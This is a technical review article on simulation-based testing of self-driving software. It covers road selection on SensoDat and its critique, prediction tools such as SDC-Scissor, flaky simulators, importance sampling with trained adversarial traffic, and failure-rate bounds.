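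In *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Ali, Stocco and colleagues (2026) describe a method for choosing which simulated roads to test. They report that it removes 89% of the tests and keeps 79% of the failing roads, meaning those the car drives off. They tried it on 32,580 roads from *SensoDat* (2024), a public collection of simulated drives. Three programs, AmbieGen, Frenetic and FreneticV, generated the roads by searching for shapes that push a car to the edge of its lane or beyond. The roads come in 36 batches, called campaigns, most with 850 to 975 roads. The driver was DAVE-2, a neural network that turns camera images into steering and throttle commands, and the tests ran in the open-source simulator Udacity.

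Running all the roads is slow but practical. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, timed similar roads in another simulator, BeamNG.tech. In one experiment 3,559 roads took about 12 seconds each, and in another, on an ordinary desktop computer, 472 roads took about 45 seconds each. If Udacity runs at a similar speed, one computer would need five to 17 days for the whole collection and three to 12 hours for a single campaign. A developer could run a campaign overnight, but even a single campaign takes too long to run after every small edit to the code.

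### Comparing roads piece by piece

Two long roads can look different and still contain the same bends, so Ali and colleagues cut each road into segments before making any comparison. At each point on the centre line, the method fits a circle through that point and its two neighbours and calculates the curvature as 1/R, where R is the circle's radius. The road counts as straight where the curvature is below 0.015 per metre (a radius above about 67 metres), and as a left or right bend elsewhere. The label changes only when three points in a row have the new label, and any piece shorter than 10 metres is merged into the one before it.

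The method then compares the bends in pairs using dynamic time warping, which stretches or squeezes one sequence of curvature values to line it up with another and measures the remaining difference. If one bend is much shorter, the method slides it along the longer one to check whether it is already contained there. The method leaves straight segments out of this comparison because they have no distinctive shape.

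Shape is only half of the comparison. For each segment the method also takes four numbers from the log of an earlier drive: how much the speed varied, how much the steering varied, how much the car's rate of turning varied, and how far the car was from the centre of its lane on average. Engineers call the last of these the cross-track error. The method scales each number to run from 0 to 1 and averages the four differences between two segments to get a behaviour distance. The total distance is

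d = (1 − w) × d_shape + w × d_behaviour,

with w normally set to 0.5. Two bends of nearly the same shape (distance 0.1) that the car handled very differently (distance 0.7) are therefore 0.4 apart.

A clustering algorithm uses these distances to group the segments. It starts with each segment in its own group and repeatedly merges the closest groups. The method keeps any segment that is still alone at the end, because no other segment can represent it, and every member of a group of two or three. From a larger group it keeps three segments, one each with low, medium and high average curvature. Any road that contains a kept segment stays in the reduced test set, and the other roads are run last.

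Finally, the method ranks the roads within each part of the queue by a score of up to 1. Half of the score reflects how complex the road's shape is, and half reflects how difficult the earlier drive was, judged by the same four signals. A road on which the car has failed before gets a bonus of 0.25 on top of this score.

Keeping every one-member group is sensible because rare situations are the easiest to lose when trimming a test set, but it protects only situations that are rare in shape or in the four signals. If a bend differs from its neighbours only in cross-track error, even by the largest possible amount, the averaging leaves it just 0.125 away from them. It can then join a large group, where the method picks representatives by curvature, regardless of how the car behaved, so a failing road could plausibly be dropped.

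### How many failing roads remain

The published results list the number of failing roads in each campaign and the percentage that the reduced set keeps, so readers can calculate how many it keeps.

| Road generator | Roads | Roads kept | Failing roads | Failing roads kept | Average retention per campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 12,496 | 2,381 (19%) | 131 | 101 | 79% |
| Frenetic | 12,135 | 445 (4%) | 148 | 89 | 61% |
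| FreneticV | 7,949 | 269 (3%) | 66 | 53 | 82% |
| All | 32,580 | 3,095 (9.5%) | 345 | 243 | 73% |

The reduction of about 90% is correct, but the 79% is the average for the AmbieGen campaigns alone. The average over all 35 campaigns that contained a failure is 73%, which the paper also gives in its conclusion. In total, the method kept 70% of the failing roads, dropping 102 of 345.

Individual campaigns kept between 44% and 100% of their failing roads. Much of this spread could be chance, because the counts are small. The three campaigns that kept every failing road had only four, five and seven of them. Losing one road in the campaign with four would have lowered its figure to 75%.

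In the last AmbieGen campaign, DAVE-2 drove the car off the road on 19 of 952 simulated roads. The method kept 206 roads, including 12 of those 19. The 746 roads it set aside were easier on average, but they included the other seven failures. The failure rate was 2% in the full set, 5.8% among the roads kept and 0.9% among those set aside.

Picking 206 of the 952 roads (22%) at random would keep about 22% of the failures on average, or about four of the 19. The method therefore did three times as well as chance in this campaign. The paper gives 0.43% for random selection, which makes the method look almost 150 times as good. That figure comes from dividing the four expected failures by all 952 roads instead of by the 19 failing ones. Over the whole collection, random picks of the same size would have kept about 33 failing roads, while the method kept 243. The method's advantage is still large,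 especially on the Frenetic roads, where it found 60% of the failures in 4% of the tests.

### What the first run already revealed

Most of this advantage comes from the behaviour data. When Ali and colleagues used road shape alone on the AmbieGen campaigns, the method kept an average of 170 roads and 18% of the failures, which is what random selection would achieve, since 170 roads are about 18% of a campaign. With behaviour data it kept 185 roads and, by their account, 82% of the failures. Shape alone also did badly on the other two groups, where it kept 5% and 3% of the failures with about 2% of the roads.

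The 15 extra roads per campaign make a surprisingly large difference, probably because the behaviour data contain the test result in another form. A car that drives off the road has a large cross-track error and usually some violent steering. Its log therefore looks unlike most others, so the clustering puts the segment in a small group and the method keeps it.

Somebody has to run every road at least once to collect these data, so the saving begins with the second run. A newly generated road has no behaviour data. Old data also become less useful when the driving software changes. For a major change, Ali and colleagues recommend relying mainly on road shape and setting the behaviour weight w to 0.2 or less. But at w = 0 the method did no better than chance on the AmbieGen roads, and they give no retention figures for w = 0.2.

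Measuring success on failures that are already known has a more basic problem. After the first run, the developer has a list of the 345 failing roads. Rerunning only those would take 1% of the tests and keep all of the failures, without any clustering. The extra 2,750 roads in the reduced set are worth running only if they catch failures that a software change introduces on roads where the car used to pass. The experiments do not measure this, because they include no modified version of DAVE-2 to run on the full collection.

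The ranking has the same weakness, since past failures raise a road's score. In the 952-road campaign, the first ten roads in the queue were all failing ones. This ordering is very useful for confirming that a repair works, but it provides little evidence of how quickly the ranking would find a new fault.

Some of the ranking figures also cannot be right. For one FreneticV campaign with 13 failing roads, the paper reports that the first ten tests reveal 87% of the failures, but ten tests can reveal at most ten of the 13, or 77%. The paper also uses a standard score that approaches 1 when failures come early in the queue. It reports 0.2 for random ordering, but its own formula gives an average of 0.5. For the 952-road campaign, it reports 0.96. Seven failures come after the first 206 roads, which limits the score for the whole queue to 0.91, so the published score may cover only the selected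 roads. Putting known failures first clearly brings them forward, but the claimed improvement of up to 95 times needs to be recalculated.

The closest thing to a test on changed software is an experiment with a second driving model, Chauffeur, which has a different design from DAVE-2 and keeps a memory of recent camera images. Ali and colleagues ran it on the roads they had selected for DAVE-2. Chauffeur failed on fewer of them, and on average the two models shared only 34% of their failures. The overlap was 52% on the Frenetic roads, 25% on AmbieGen's and 21% on FreneticV's. Chauffeur's failure retention cannot be calculated because it wasn't run on the omitted roads, but the low overlap suggests that it would be well below 73%. A retrained version of the same model would probably share more failures with its predecessor than Chauffeur did with DAVE-2, but the experiment doesn't show how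 many more.

### Predicting failures from the road alone

Earlier tools were designed to avoid the first run. *Single and Multi-objective Test Cases Prioritization for Self-driving Cars in Virtual Environments* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2021) describes SDC-Prioritizer, which computes 16 features of each road, such as its length and number of turns, and searches for an order that puts dissimilar, quick-to-run roads near the front. It needed 25.5% less time than a random order to find failures, but only 3% less than a simple rule that always adds the most useful remaining test. Computing the order added less than half a percent to the running time.

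SDC-Scissor, the tool in the 2022 paper, skips any new road that its model predicts the car will pass. Its developers trained standard statistical models on thousands of roads with known results. Birchler and colleagues report a recall (the same quantity as failure retention) of 80%. In one experiment, they drew roads from a pool in which about one in twenty failed. Over 30 rounds, the tool examined 859 roads, of which 50 were failing, and selected 300, including 40 of the failing ones. The ten failing roads it missed were 1.8% of those it skipped, compared with a failure rate of 5.8% overall.

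SDC-Scissor found more new failures than random generation did in the same amount of time. In six hours, random generation ran 472 roads and found 195 failures. With SDC-Scissor filtering the roads, the same computer ran 405 and found 265. Another version, which started with only 60 training roads and learned as it ran, found 256. Defining the road features took about a week of programming, which random generation doesn't need.

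The results were worse for a careful driving program. Birchler and colleagues tested one that slows down for each bend according to its radius and the grip of the road. It failed on 19% of its roads, against 45% for the main program they tested. The best-balanced model caught only 57% of the careful program's failures, and a model trained on one program made poorer predictions for another. This matters for safety because a system that is nearly ready for release should resemble the careful program. Its remaining failures are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from.

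The 2025 competition that Birchler and colleagues ran for such tools also used the SensoDat roads. Each tool could study 80% of a campaign and then picked roads from the other 20%. Random picking needed 156 seconds of simulation per failure, and the best tool, ITS4SDC, needed 65. The organisers did not measure how many failures the tools missed. The rough estimate made earlier, which put ITS4SDC at about four failures in five, gives 58% for Graph Selector, 48% for DETOUR and 37% for CertiFail. The organisers planned to add other measures, obstacles and weather in later editions.

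Crespo-Rodriguez, Birchler and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics*, computed 200 features for each of 6,122 SensoDat roads, half of them failing. Of these features, 19 came from the road and 181 from the drive. They used instance space analysis to select the ten features that best separated failing roads from passing ones, and to plot the roads on a two-dimensional map. The typical failing road had a long straight stretch followed by a sharp bend, so the car reached the bend too fast. Shorter roads also failed more often, whereas in the 2022 study, picking the longest roads had worked better than picking at random. A rule of thumb about which roads are hard may therefore not hold for another collection.

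Their best model caught 91.5% of the failing roads with both road and driving features, 86.9% with road features alone and 80.5% with driving features alone. They present this as prediction without running the test, but driving features exist only after a run. The relevant figure for a road that nobody has simulated yet is therefore 86.9%, which means missing about one failure in eight. They note that a new driver or simulator would require retraining.

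Road shape is useful here, although it was nearly useless in the experiment by Ali and colleagues. This is probably because the tools use it differently. A clustering method keeps a variety of shapes, both hard and easy, while a trained model selects roads that resemble those on which the car failed. The trained model needs many failures to learn from, and the balanced sample contained about 3,060.

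The balanced sample also inflates the share of selected roads that actually fail, which was 91% for the model with road features. If only one road in a hundred failed, as with DAVE-2, and the model made errors at the same rates as before, it would select about nine roads in a hundred, and fewer than one in ten of those would fail. It would avoid nine tenths of the runs but still miss 13% of the failures.

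### Failures that come and go

Whether a car fails on a road depends heavily on the driver and the simulator, so none of these figures reflects the roads alone. DAVE-2 in Udacity failed on 1% of the SensoDat roads. In the competition, where BeamNG.tech's own driver had produced the results, 38% of randomly picked roads were failing. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues used results from the same driver and say they included every failing road, yet their 3,060 failing roads would be only about 9% of the collection. The two studies may have set different limits for leaving the lane. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) gives an example in which the same lane-keeping model, on the same road, failed in BeamNG and in a simulator called Donkey but passed in Udacity.

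Test results can also differ between runs when nothing has changed, and engineers call such tests flaky. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran 220 traffic scenarios ten times each in CARLA, a detailed simulator built on a game engine. The recorded drives diverged in every scenario, and in 96 of them (44%) the number of safety violations differed between runs. In one, a neighbouring car sometimes pulled ahead and cut in, causing a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind and caused a milder one. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky.

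The differences usually began as the simulator set up the scene. In 217 of the 220 CARLA scenarios, two runs differed within the first three observations. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences then grow through the movements of the surrounding traffic. Game engines run many tasks at once in no guaranteed order, and rounding errors can add further variation. The system under test can also introduce randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) describes lift-control software that can send different lifts for identical requests, even in a deterministic simulator.

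The 44% needs careful interpretation because Osikowicz and colleagues counted a scenario as flaky if one run had one collision and another had two, although both runs would be failures. Collisions with other vehicles and driving too slowly varied most between runs, while driving out of the lane varied very little. The SensoDat roads have no other traffic, so lane-keeping tests on them are probably more repeatable than the CARLA scenarios, although the study did not include Udacity or BeamNG.

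Even a little flakiness matters for a method that learns from a single earlier run. If a road makes the car fail in three runs out of ten, there is a 70% chance that one run records a pass, but only about a 3% chance that ten runs all do. After a single pass, the road gets no bonus for past failure, its driving data may look ordinary, and the method can drop it as redundant. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, studied flakiness in programs that search for dangerous scenarios. Osikowicz and colleagues report that the study found flaky results can also seriously distort such a search, because the program uses each result to choose the next scenario.

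Osikowicz and colleagues recommend running at least 30 scenarios ten times each to check a simulator before relying on it, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes a run. Repeating tests can use up the time a smaller test set saves. Running the 206 selected roads ten times each would take 2,060 runs, more than twice as many as running all 952 once. In the time needed to run the full set once, a developer could run each selected road four times. That would be better for catching intermittent failures on hard roads, but it would leave the other 746 roads untested.

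### Daily tests and safety claims

In daily regression testing, losing a quarter of the failures can be acceptable. The developer wants to know within an hour or two whether the latest change broke something, and a serious fault will usually affect several roads, so the reduced set needs to contain only one of them. False alarms are also a problem. *SensoDat* notes that a flaky test can stop an automatic release process even when the driving software has no fault. A small set that the team can run often, and repeat when a result looks odd, may well find more faults in a month than a large one that the team rarely has time to finish.

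The method's weakness is that it selects the same roads every day as long as the stored driving data stay the same, so the seven failing roads it dropped today will be missing again tomorrow. If the developer instead drew 206 of the 952 roads at random each day, any given failing road would have a 91% chance of being run within ten days. A sensible compromise would be to devote most of each day's testing to the selected roads and the rest to a random draw from the others.

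In a safety case, a failure that the team hasn't found matters as much as a known one. The developer may repair the 12 known failures and see the car pass all 206 selected roads, but that result doesn't show whether the car would pass the seven failing roads that the team set aside. The three-quarters retention rate can't settle this either, because it is an average over old failures of one model, and an assessor has no reason to assume that it applies to new failures of the next version.

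Running the omitted tests later makes up for this loss, provided that the team runs all of them on the version it intends to release. Ali and colleagues keep the omitted roads in the queue so that they can be run later. They also suggest that a team could repair the first failures before continuing. This is efficient for development, but the two parts of the test set then apply to different versions of the software, so the team has to run the first part again for the safety case. In the example, the team would run 206 tests, make the repairs, and then run all 952 roads, for a total of 1,158 runs. At the speeds measured in BeamNG, this takes between four and 15 hours on one computer. If the last round reveals another failure, the team has to repair it and start the round again. For simulated lane-keeping tests, saving time is a good reason to postpone most of the roads but a poor reason to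 leave them out of the evidence for a release.

If the full set is too expensive to run, a random sample of the omitted tests can provide some of the missing evidence. If the team drew 300 of the 746 omitted roads at random, it would have a 97% chance of including at least one of the seven that fail. If all 300 passed, it could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of the omitted roads fail.

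Even a perfect result on all 952 roads would not show how often the software would fail in real driving, because the generators searched for difficult road shapes and the collection includes no other traffic or bad weather.

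## Highway driving: making simulated traffic more dangerous on purpose

Testers who pick difficult situations usually can't estimate how often the system will fail in real use. Importance sampling, a statistical technique, makes this possible. Testers make dangerous situations more common by a known factor, then reduce the weight of each failure in those situations by the same factor. Much of the work on cars uses simulated traffic, because crashes are so rare that measuring their rate directly would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

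### Counting each failure for less

Let x stand for everything that varies in a test, such as the starting positions of the surrounding cars and every manoeuvre they make afterwards. In real traffic x occurs with probability p(x). The testers draw x from a different distribution, q(x), in which dangerous cases are more common. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, give the standard estimate of the failure rate from N tests:

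estimated rate = (1/N) × Σ f(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where f is 1 if the test ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p/q is the weight of the test. If a situation is 50 times as common in the tests as on the road, a failure in it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

Suppose a car crashes in one run in a million. By the earlier formula for random tests, estimating that rate with a standard error of 10% takes about 100 million ordinary runs. Now suppose the testers make every crash 10,000 times as common. One run in 100 then ends in a crash, each crash has a weight of 1/10,000, and 9,900 runs are enough. Those runs would contain about 99 crashes, so the estimated crash rate would be 99 × 1/10,000 divided by 9,900, which is again one in a million.

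The saving is this large because all the crashes in the example have the same weight. *Flow to Rare Events* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives the ideal q, which contains only crashes, in the same proportions as in real traffic. Every test would then have a weight equal to the crash rate, so a single test would give the exact crash rate. Building this distribution requires already knowing all the crashes and how common they are, so practical methods try to approximate it.

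Every situation that can occur in real traffic and cause a failure must have some chance of selection, so its q(x) must be above zero. The estimate is then unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions approaches the true rate.

### Teaching background cars when to cut in

Ye and colleagues credit Ding Zhao and co-authors with the first use of importance sampling to estimate the crash risk of automated vehicles, in a 2016 study of lane changes. Early work mostly covered short scenes with few other cars. Importance sampling is much harder for a longer drive, because x includes every decision by every surrounding car, many times a second, and the weight of the drive is the product of one ratio p/q for each decision. Even small changes to many decisions make these weights useless, because a few drives with enormous weights dominate the estimate. If 200 decisions each contribute a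 factor of 0.9 or 1.1, the weight can be anything from less than a billionth to nearly 200 million.

In 2021 a group at the University of Michigan found a way around this by changing only what selected cars did at selected moments. Every other decision stayed as it would be in natural traffic, so its ratio was exactly 1. But the group chose those moments with hand-written rules, which limited how long and complicated a drive could be. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) replaced the rules with a neural network.

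They first built a model of natural traffic from two large collections of driving recorded at the university. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns each background car a probability for each of 33 manoeuvres: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 levels of braking and acceleration. They could not use the standard drivers in SUMO, their traffic simulator, because SUMO's designers made those drivers incapable of crashing.

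At each moment a formula then estimates which background car could do most to cause a crash within about the next second, and by which manoeuvre. The neural network only sets how likely that car is to carry out the manoeuvre. Otherwise that car drives naturally, as all the others do throughout. Suppose a driver in this position would naturally cut in once in 10,000 moments, and the network raises this to one in ten. If the car cuts in and a crash follows, the crash's weight is multiplied by 1/1,000. Each moment at which the car could have cut in but didn't multiplies the weight by about 1.11, so a network that makes cars aggressive all the time produces very uneven weights.

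The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher reward. A drive without a crash earned zero, and a drive with a crash earned

reward = −W × W′,

where W is the weight the crash would have in the traffic that the network currently produces, and W′ is its weight in the traffic that generated the training data. A penalty for crashes looks odd in a program that is meant to cause them. But the average penalty equals the variance of a single test result plus a constant, and the network can reduce it only by making the crashes that matter most in real traffic more frequent in the tests, which lowers their weight. A network rewarded for any crash at all would have no reason to prefer the likely ones.

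Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on this kind of problem, because almost all the driving data contained nothing to learn from. Feng and colleagues therefore deleted every moment at which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the risk of a crash, and joined up the moments that remained. In a preliminary experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, including all of four drives in five. The word "dense" in the paper's title refers to the remaining data.

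Feng and colleagues also had to stop the network from choosing its own training data. If the network never selects a certain manoeuvre, the data won't include the crashes that manoeuvre would cause. The network can even reduce its penalty by avoiding crashes that are hard to evaluate. When they let the network generate its own data, crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like success, but the finished tests underestimated the car's crash rate. In the final version, a fixed rule generated the training data and selected the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

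### From simulation to the test track

Feng and colleagues then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a four-kilometre highway loop at the American Center for Mobility in Michigan and on the streets of Mcity. The tracks had no other traffic. The car reported its position by radio to the simulator, where a copy of it drove among the background cars, and the simulator sent their positions back with an average delay of 33 milliseconds. The real car braked and swerved for these simulated cars, and hitting one did no damage.

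Each count in the table is the number of tests needed for a 90% confidence interval that extends 30% on either side of the estimated crash rate. The speed-ups for the two tracks are calculated from these counts.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
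| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, Mcity | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

At $146 a run, the price calculated earlier, 117 runs at Mcity would cost about $17,000, and 21 million would cost about $3 billion.

The upper end of the reported range of 1,000 to 100,000 comes from the track tests, which used simplified traffic. With the full traffic model, the real car would still have needed around 10,000 loops, too many for a university group. The researchers therefore switched to a simpler model that combined two standard formulas, for following and changing lanes, with some randomness, so the track results give the crash rate only for that simpler traffic. About 2,000 is a better guide to what the method saves in realistic traffic,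 and the university's own account (Michigan Engineering, 2023) also reports a saving in the thousands.

The car's software also received the positions of the other vehicles by radio, so its cameras and laser scanner didn't have to detect them. The tests covered how the car plans and carries out its movements with real brakes and tyres, but not whether its sensors would miss a vehicle.

In the two-lane simulation, the car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives with natural traffic and about three times in 1,000 with the trained traffic. Crashes were 20,000 times as common, but the number of tests needed fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. With equal weights, about 30 crashes from 9,400 drives would have met the precision target. The actual tests needed roughly 290 crashes.

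Feng and colleagues checked for bias by also running 234 million drives in natural traffic, which produced about 37 crashes. The weighted crash rates from the trained traffic agreed with these results, both in total and for each type of crash. With only about 37 crashes, the natural crash rate is uncertain by about 27%, so the comparison could not have detected a smaller bias. The natural drives also limit how much the trained traffic can have missed. If a type of crash never happened in them, its rate is at most about three divided by the number of drives, which is about 8% of the total crash rate. This is strong evidence, but only for one driving program on one stretch of simulated road.

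The same trained traffic also tested a second driving program accurately, without retraining and again about 1,000 times faster. Being able to reuse the traffic matters to a developer who updates the software often. The speed-ups don't include the computing time for training, for which the university used 500 processor cores.

### More variables and other machines

Ye and colleagues extended the approach to continuous manoeuvres, so that a car can brake by any amount instead of one chosen from a list. Their method learns the distribution of dangerous traffic with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network that can both generate examples and calculate the exact probability of each one, which is needed to compute the weights. It learns from near misses as well as crashes by giving each situation a score that rises towards 1 as the time left before a collision falls to zero. In simulated car-following,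 it needed 86.1% fewer tests than natural traffic, a speed-up of about seven times. This can't be compared fairly with Michigan's factor of 2,000, because the number of tests can be reduced more when crashes are rarer in natural traffic.

Kruse and colleagues studied problems with many variables, including an F-16 fighter jet whose automatic system has to pull it out of a dive while its roll and pitch sensors drift. Each simulated run has 202 variables and can end with the jet hitting the ground or stalling. A common way to build q is to fit several bell-shaped clusters to the failures found so far. But describing how 202 variables vary together takes more than 20,000 numbers for each cluster, which can't be estimated reliably from a few thousand examples. Kruse and colleagues assumed that the failures in each cluster vary mainly along eight directions, which reduces this to about 1,600 numbers.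 Clusters of this kind gave the most accurate failure rate in all five of their test problems. But the assumption also covers failures that nobody has seen yet, and a new kind of failure may not lie along any of the eight directions.

Capito, Castillo and Weng (2024), in *Repeatable and Reliable Efforts of Accelerated Risk Assessment in Robot Testing*, asked whether two laboratories would get the same answer. They ran Michigan's 2021 method 100 times on the same simulated car and got 100 different risk estimates. Some variation is normal in any random sample. The bigger problem was that the number of tests also varied widely and unpredictably, up to nearly 90,000 for this car and about 4,000 for a worse one. The method stops as soon as the estimate looks precise enough, so a tester cannot know in advance how many tests to budget for.

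Their alternative sets the number of tests in advance, based on how far q departs from p. It then rounds the result to a grid whose starting point the regulator chooses at random, so that small differences between laboratories' results usually disappear. They tried it on a simulated pendulum and on Rabbit, a simulated two-legged robot that is pushed while walking. Every repetition gave the same answer for the same controller. With the usual stopping rule, 35 of 1,225 comparisons between Rabbit's two controllers ranked the riskier one as safer.

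This agreement requires many tests. The pendulum needed 145,800 for an answer guaranteed to within ten percentage points, whereas about 185 ordinary random tests would give that accuracy with 95% confidence. That accuracy may be enough to compare two walking robots that often fall over, but for a car that crashes once in a million drives, the approach would need a far finer grid and many more tests.

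### A missing type of crash

Suppose again that a car crashes once in a million runs. One tenth of the crashes happen when another car cuts in, and the rest happen when the car ahead swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle. The sampler has learned to produce only the cut-in crashes, and it makes them 100,000 times as common, so they occur in 1% of runs. After 9,900 runs the testers have seen 99 crashes, each with a weight of 1/100,000. They report a rate of one in ten million with a standard error of 10%. The true rate is ten times higher, but the testers can't tell this from their results, because the standard error reflects only the crashes they saw.

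A sampler that leaves the swerve at its natural frequency, instead of excluding it, meets the condition for an unbiased estimate, but this barely helps. A crash of this type has a 0.9% chance of appearing in 9,900 runs. If one does appear, its weight is about 1, and it raises the estimate to about one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The average over many repetitions is correct, but a developer will normally do the exercise once, and about 99 times out of 100 the estimate will be ten times too low.

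*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) proves a general version of this result and gives an example in which the estimate is about 50% too low while the apparent error is below 5%. Making the known crashes even more common shrinks the apparent error further without correcting the estimate. The danger of underestimating is greatest for systems that contain neural networks, because engineers cannot work out from the design where all the failures are.

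Not every omission matters, however. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers failures in two separate regions, one much more likely than the other, and argues that the usual mathematical standard for a good sampler can be too strict. If the neglected region holds a thousandth of the risk, leaving it out makes the estimate only 0.1% too low. But testers need other information to know that the neglected region holds so little of the risk.

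Runs in natural traffic are one such source, and a developer could use fewer of them than Michigan did. In the example, three million runs would have a 93% chance of producing at least one swerve crash. That is many more than 9,900 but far fewer than 100 million. A developer could also repeat this check only after major changes to the software, but might then miss a new type of crash introduced by a small change.

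### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

Another way to look for missing types of crash is adversarial search, in which a program searches for any way to make the system fail. The Stanford AI Lab distinguishes three tasks: finding any disturbance that causes a failure (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability that some failure will occur, which is the only one of the three that gives a failure rate.

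Feng and colleagues' preliminary experiment was a search of this kind. The network controlled the eight nearest cars and earned 20 points for every crash. In one of the crashes it found, three cars boxed in the car under test. In another, a car cut in and forced it to brake, and nearly three seconds later a second car moved into its path. Engineers can fix the planning software and run such cases again. But the share of drives that end in a crash depends on how good the network is at causing crashes, so it doesn't show how often the car will crash on the road. Even in the traffic trained for estimation, leaving out the weights would overstate the risk by a factor of 20,000. In *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a NASA presentation on combining the two approaches, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) also warn that probabilities from accelerated tests may be misleading.

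*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the first use of two such methods on a commercial self-driving truck system. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to look for likely paths to a failure, and diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model to produce disturbances that cause one. Both found rare failures where ordinary random testing found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, so that engineers could reproduce the same fault in other scenarios. The paper's two stated contributions are finding and diagnosing failures, not estimating how often they would happen, although its title mentions importance sampling.

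A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the system may be safe or the search may have been poor. Unlike a series of random trials without a failure, it puts no upper limit on the failure rate. Search and estimation therefore work best together, with the search finding types of failure that the sampler must then include.

### Upper bounds that allow for missed failures

Some researchers try to guarantee an upper limit on the failure rate rather than estimate the exact rate. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* assumes that danger increases steadily with each variable, so a car that stays safe when the vehicle ahead brakes at a certain strength from a certain distance is also safe when that vehicle brakes more gently from further away. Under this assumption, each safe run shows that a range of milder situations is safe too. The method treats all remaining situations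 as failures, uses a neural network to draw the boundary of this region, and estimates the region's probability by importance sampling. Since the region contains every real failure and some safe situations, its probability is an upper limit on the failure rate, apart from sampling error.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black Box Systems* develops the theory further and applies it to driving software. The guarantee is useful where the assumption is plausible, as in simple car-following, but the assumption is doubtful elsewhere. Capito and colleagues note that a harder push doesn't necessarily make a walking robot more likely to fall, and a self-driving car that brakes for a sudden cut-in may react worse to a gradual one. The method also assumes that the variables follow bell-shaped distributions, but traffic variables often don't.

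Other bounds assume nothing about the shape of the danger but need a limit on the weights. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with guarantees for a finite number of tests, and discusses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. If no failure can have a weight above 1/10,000, about 15,000 tests are enough for Hoeffding's inequality to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most one in a million above the estimate. If a neglected type of failure could have a weight of 1, the same guarantee takes 1.5 trillion tests, far more than ordinary random testing would need. The bound accounts for missed failures, but it is useful only to someone who can already rule out large weights. In an overview for the *Journal of the Operations Research Society of China* (2025),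 Bai, Huang, Lam and Zhao also treat underestimation as a central problem and favour deliberately cautious estimates.

### How often dangerous traffic really occurs

None of these guarantees covers an error in p, the model of natural traffic. The weights are proportional to p, so if drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as in the model, the estimated rate of those crashes is a third of the true rate, however many tests the developer runs. Errors can also multiply: if a crash depends on ten successive decisions by other drivers, and each is 10% more common in reality than in the model, the crash is 2.6 times as common as in the model.

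The model is also least reliable for the rare behaviour that leads to crashes, because recordings of ordinary driving contain few examples of it. Traffic in one Michigan city may differ from traffic elsewhere too. By "unbiased", Feng and colleagues mean that their estimates match their model of natural traffic on average. The 234 million simulated drives don't test whether that model matches real traffic.

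Better traffic data can improve old results without new tests, because testers calculate the weights after the drives. If a developer has stored each drive and the probabilities used to generate it, anyone with those records and a better estimate of p can recalculate the crash rate. This works only if the tests included enough of the situations that turned out to be more common than first estimated. Outsiders also need the data to be public, and Capito and colleagues found that the traffic distribution behind Michigan's 2021 method was not.

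They expect regulators or standards bodies to specify p for official tests. This would at least make competing products comparable, even if the specified traffic were somewhat wrong. No such standard exists for legged robots, so they had to make up a distribution of pushes for Rabbit, and their risk estimates are weak evidence of how often the robot would fall over in a warehouse. There is far more data for cars, but Feng and colleagues still modelled only the shape of the road and the movements of vehicles. They suggest collecting more driving data to add weather, and those data would have to include how often fog or heavy rain occurs and how other drivers behave in it.

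## Weather, light and sensor faults: choosing which combinations to test

Fog, low sun and faulty sensors are uncommon, so a smaller test set can easily miss them. Suppose a condition is present in 1% of real operation. If testers draw 1,000 tests at random from real operation, the chance that none includes the condition is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. With only 100 tests, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

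A test set can include the condition and still miss a fault. About ten of the 1,000 tests include the condition, and a machine that fails one in ten such tests has a 35% chance of passing them all. Combinations of conditions are rarer still. Two independent conditions that each occur in 1% of tests coincide in one test out of 10,000, so 1,000 random tests have a 90% chance of missing the combination. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with unusual road layouts, which often take a very large number of test cases to cover.

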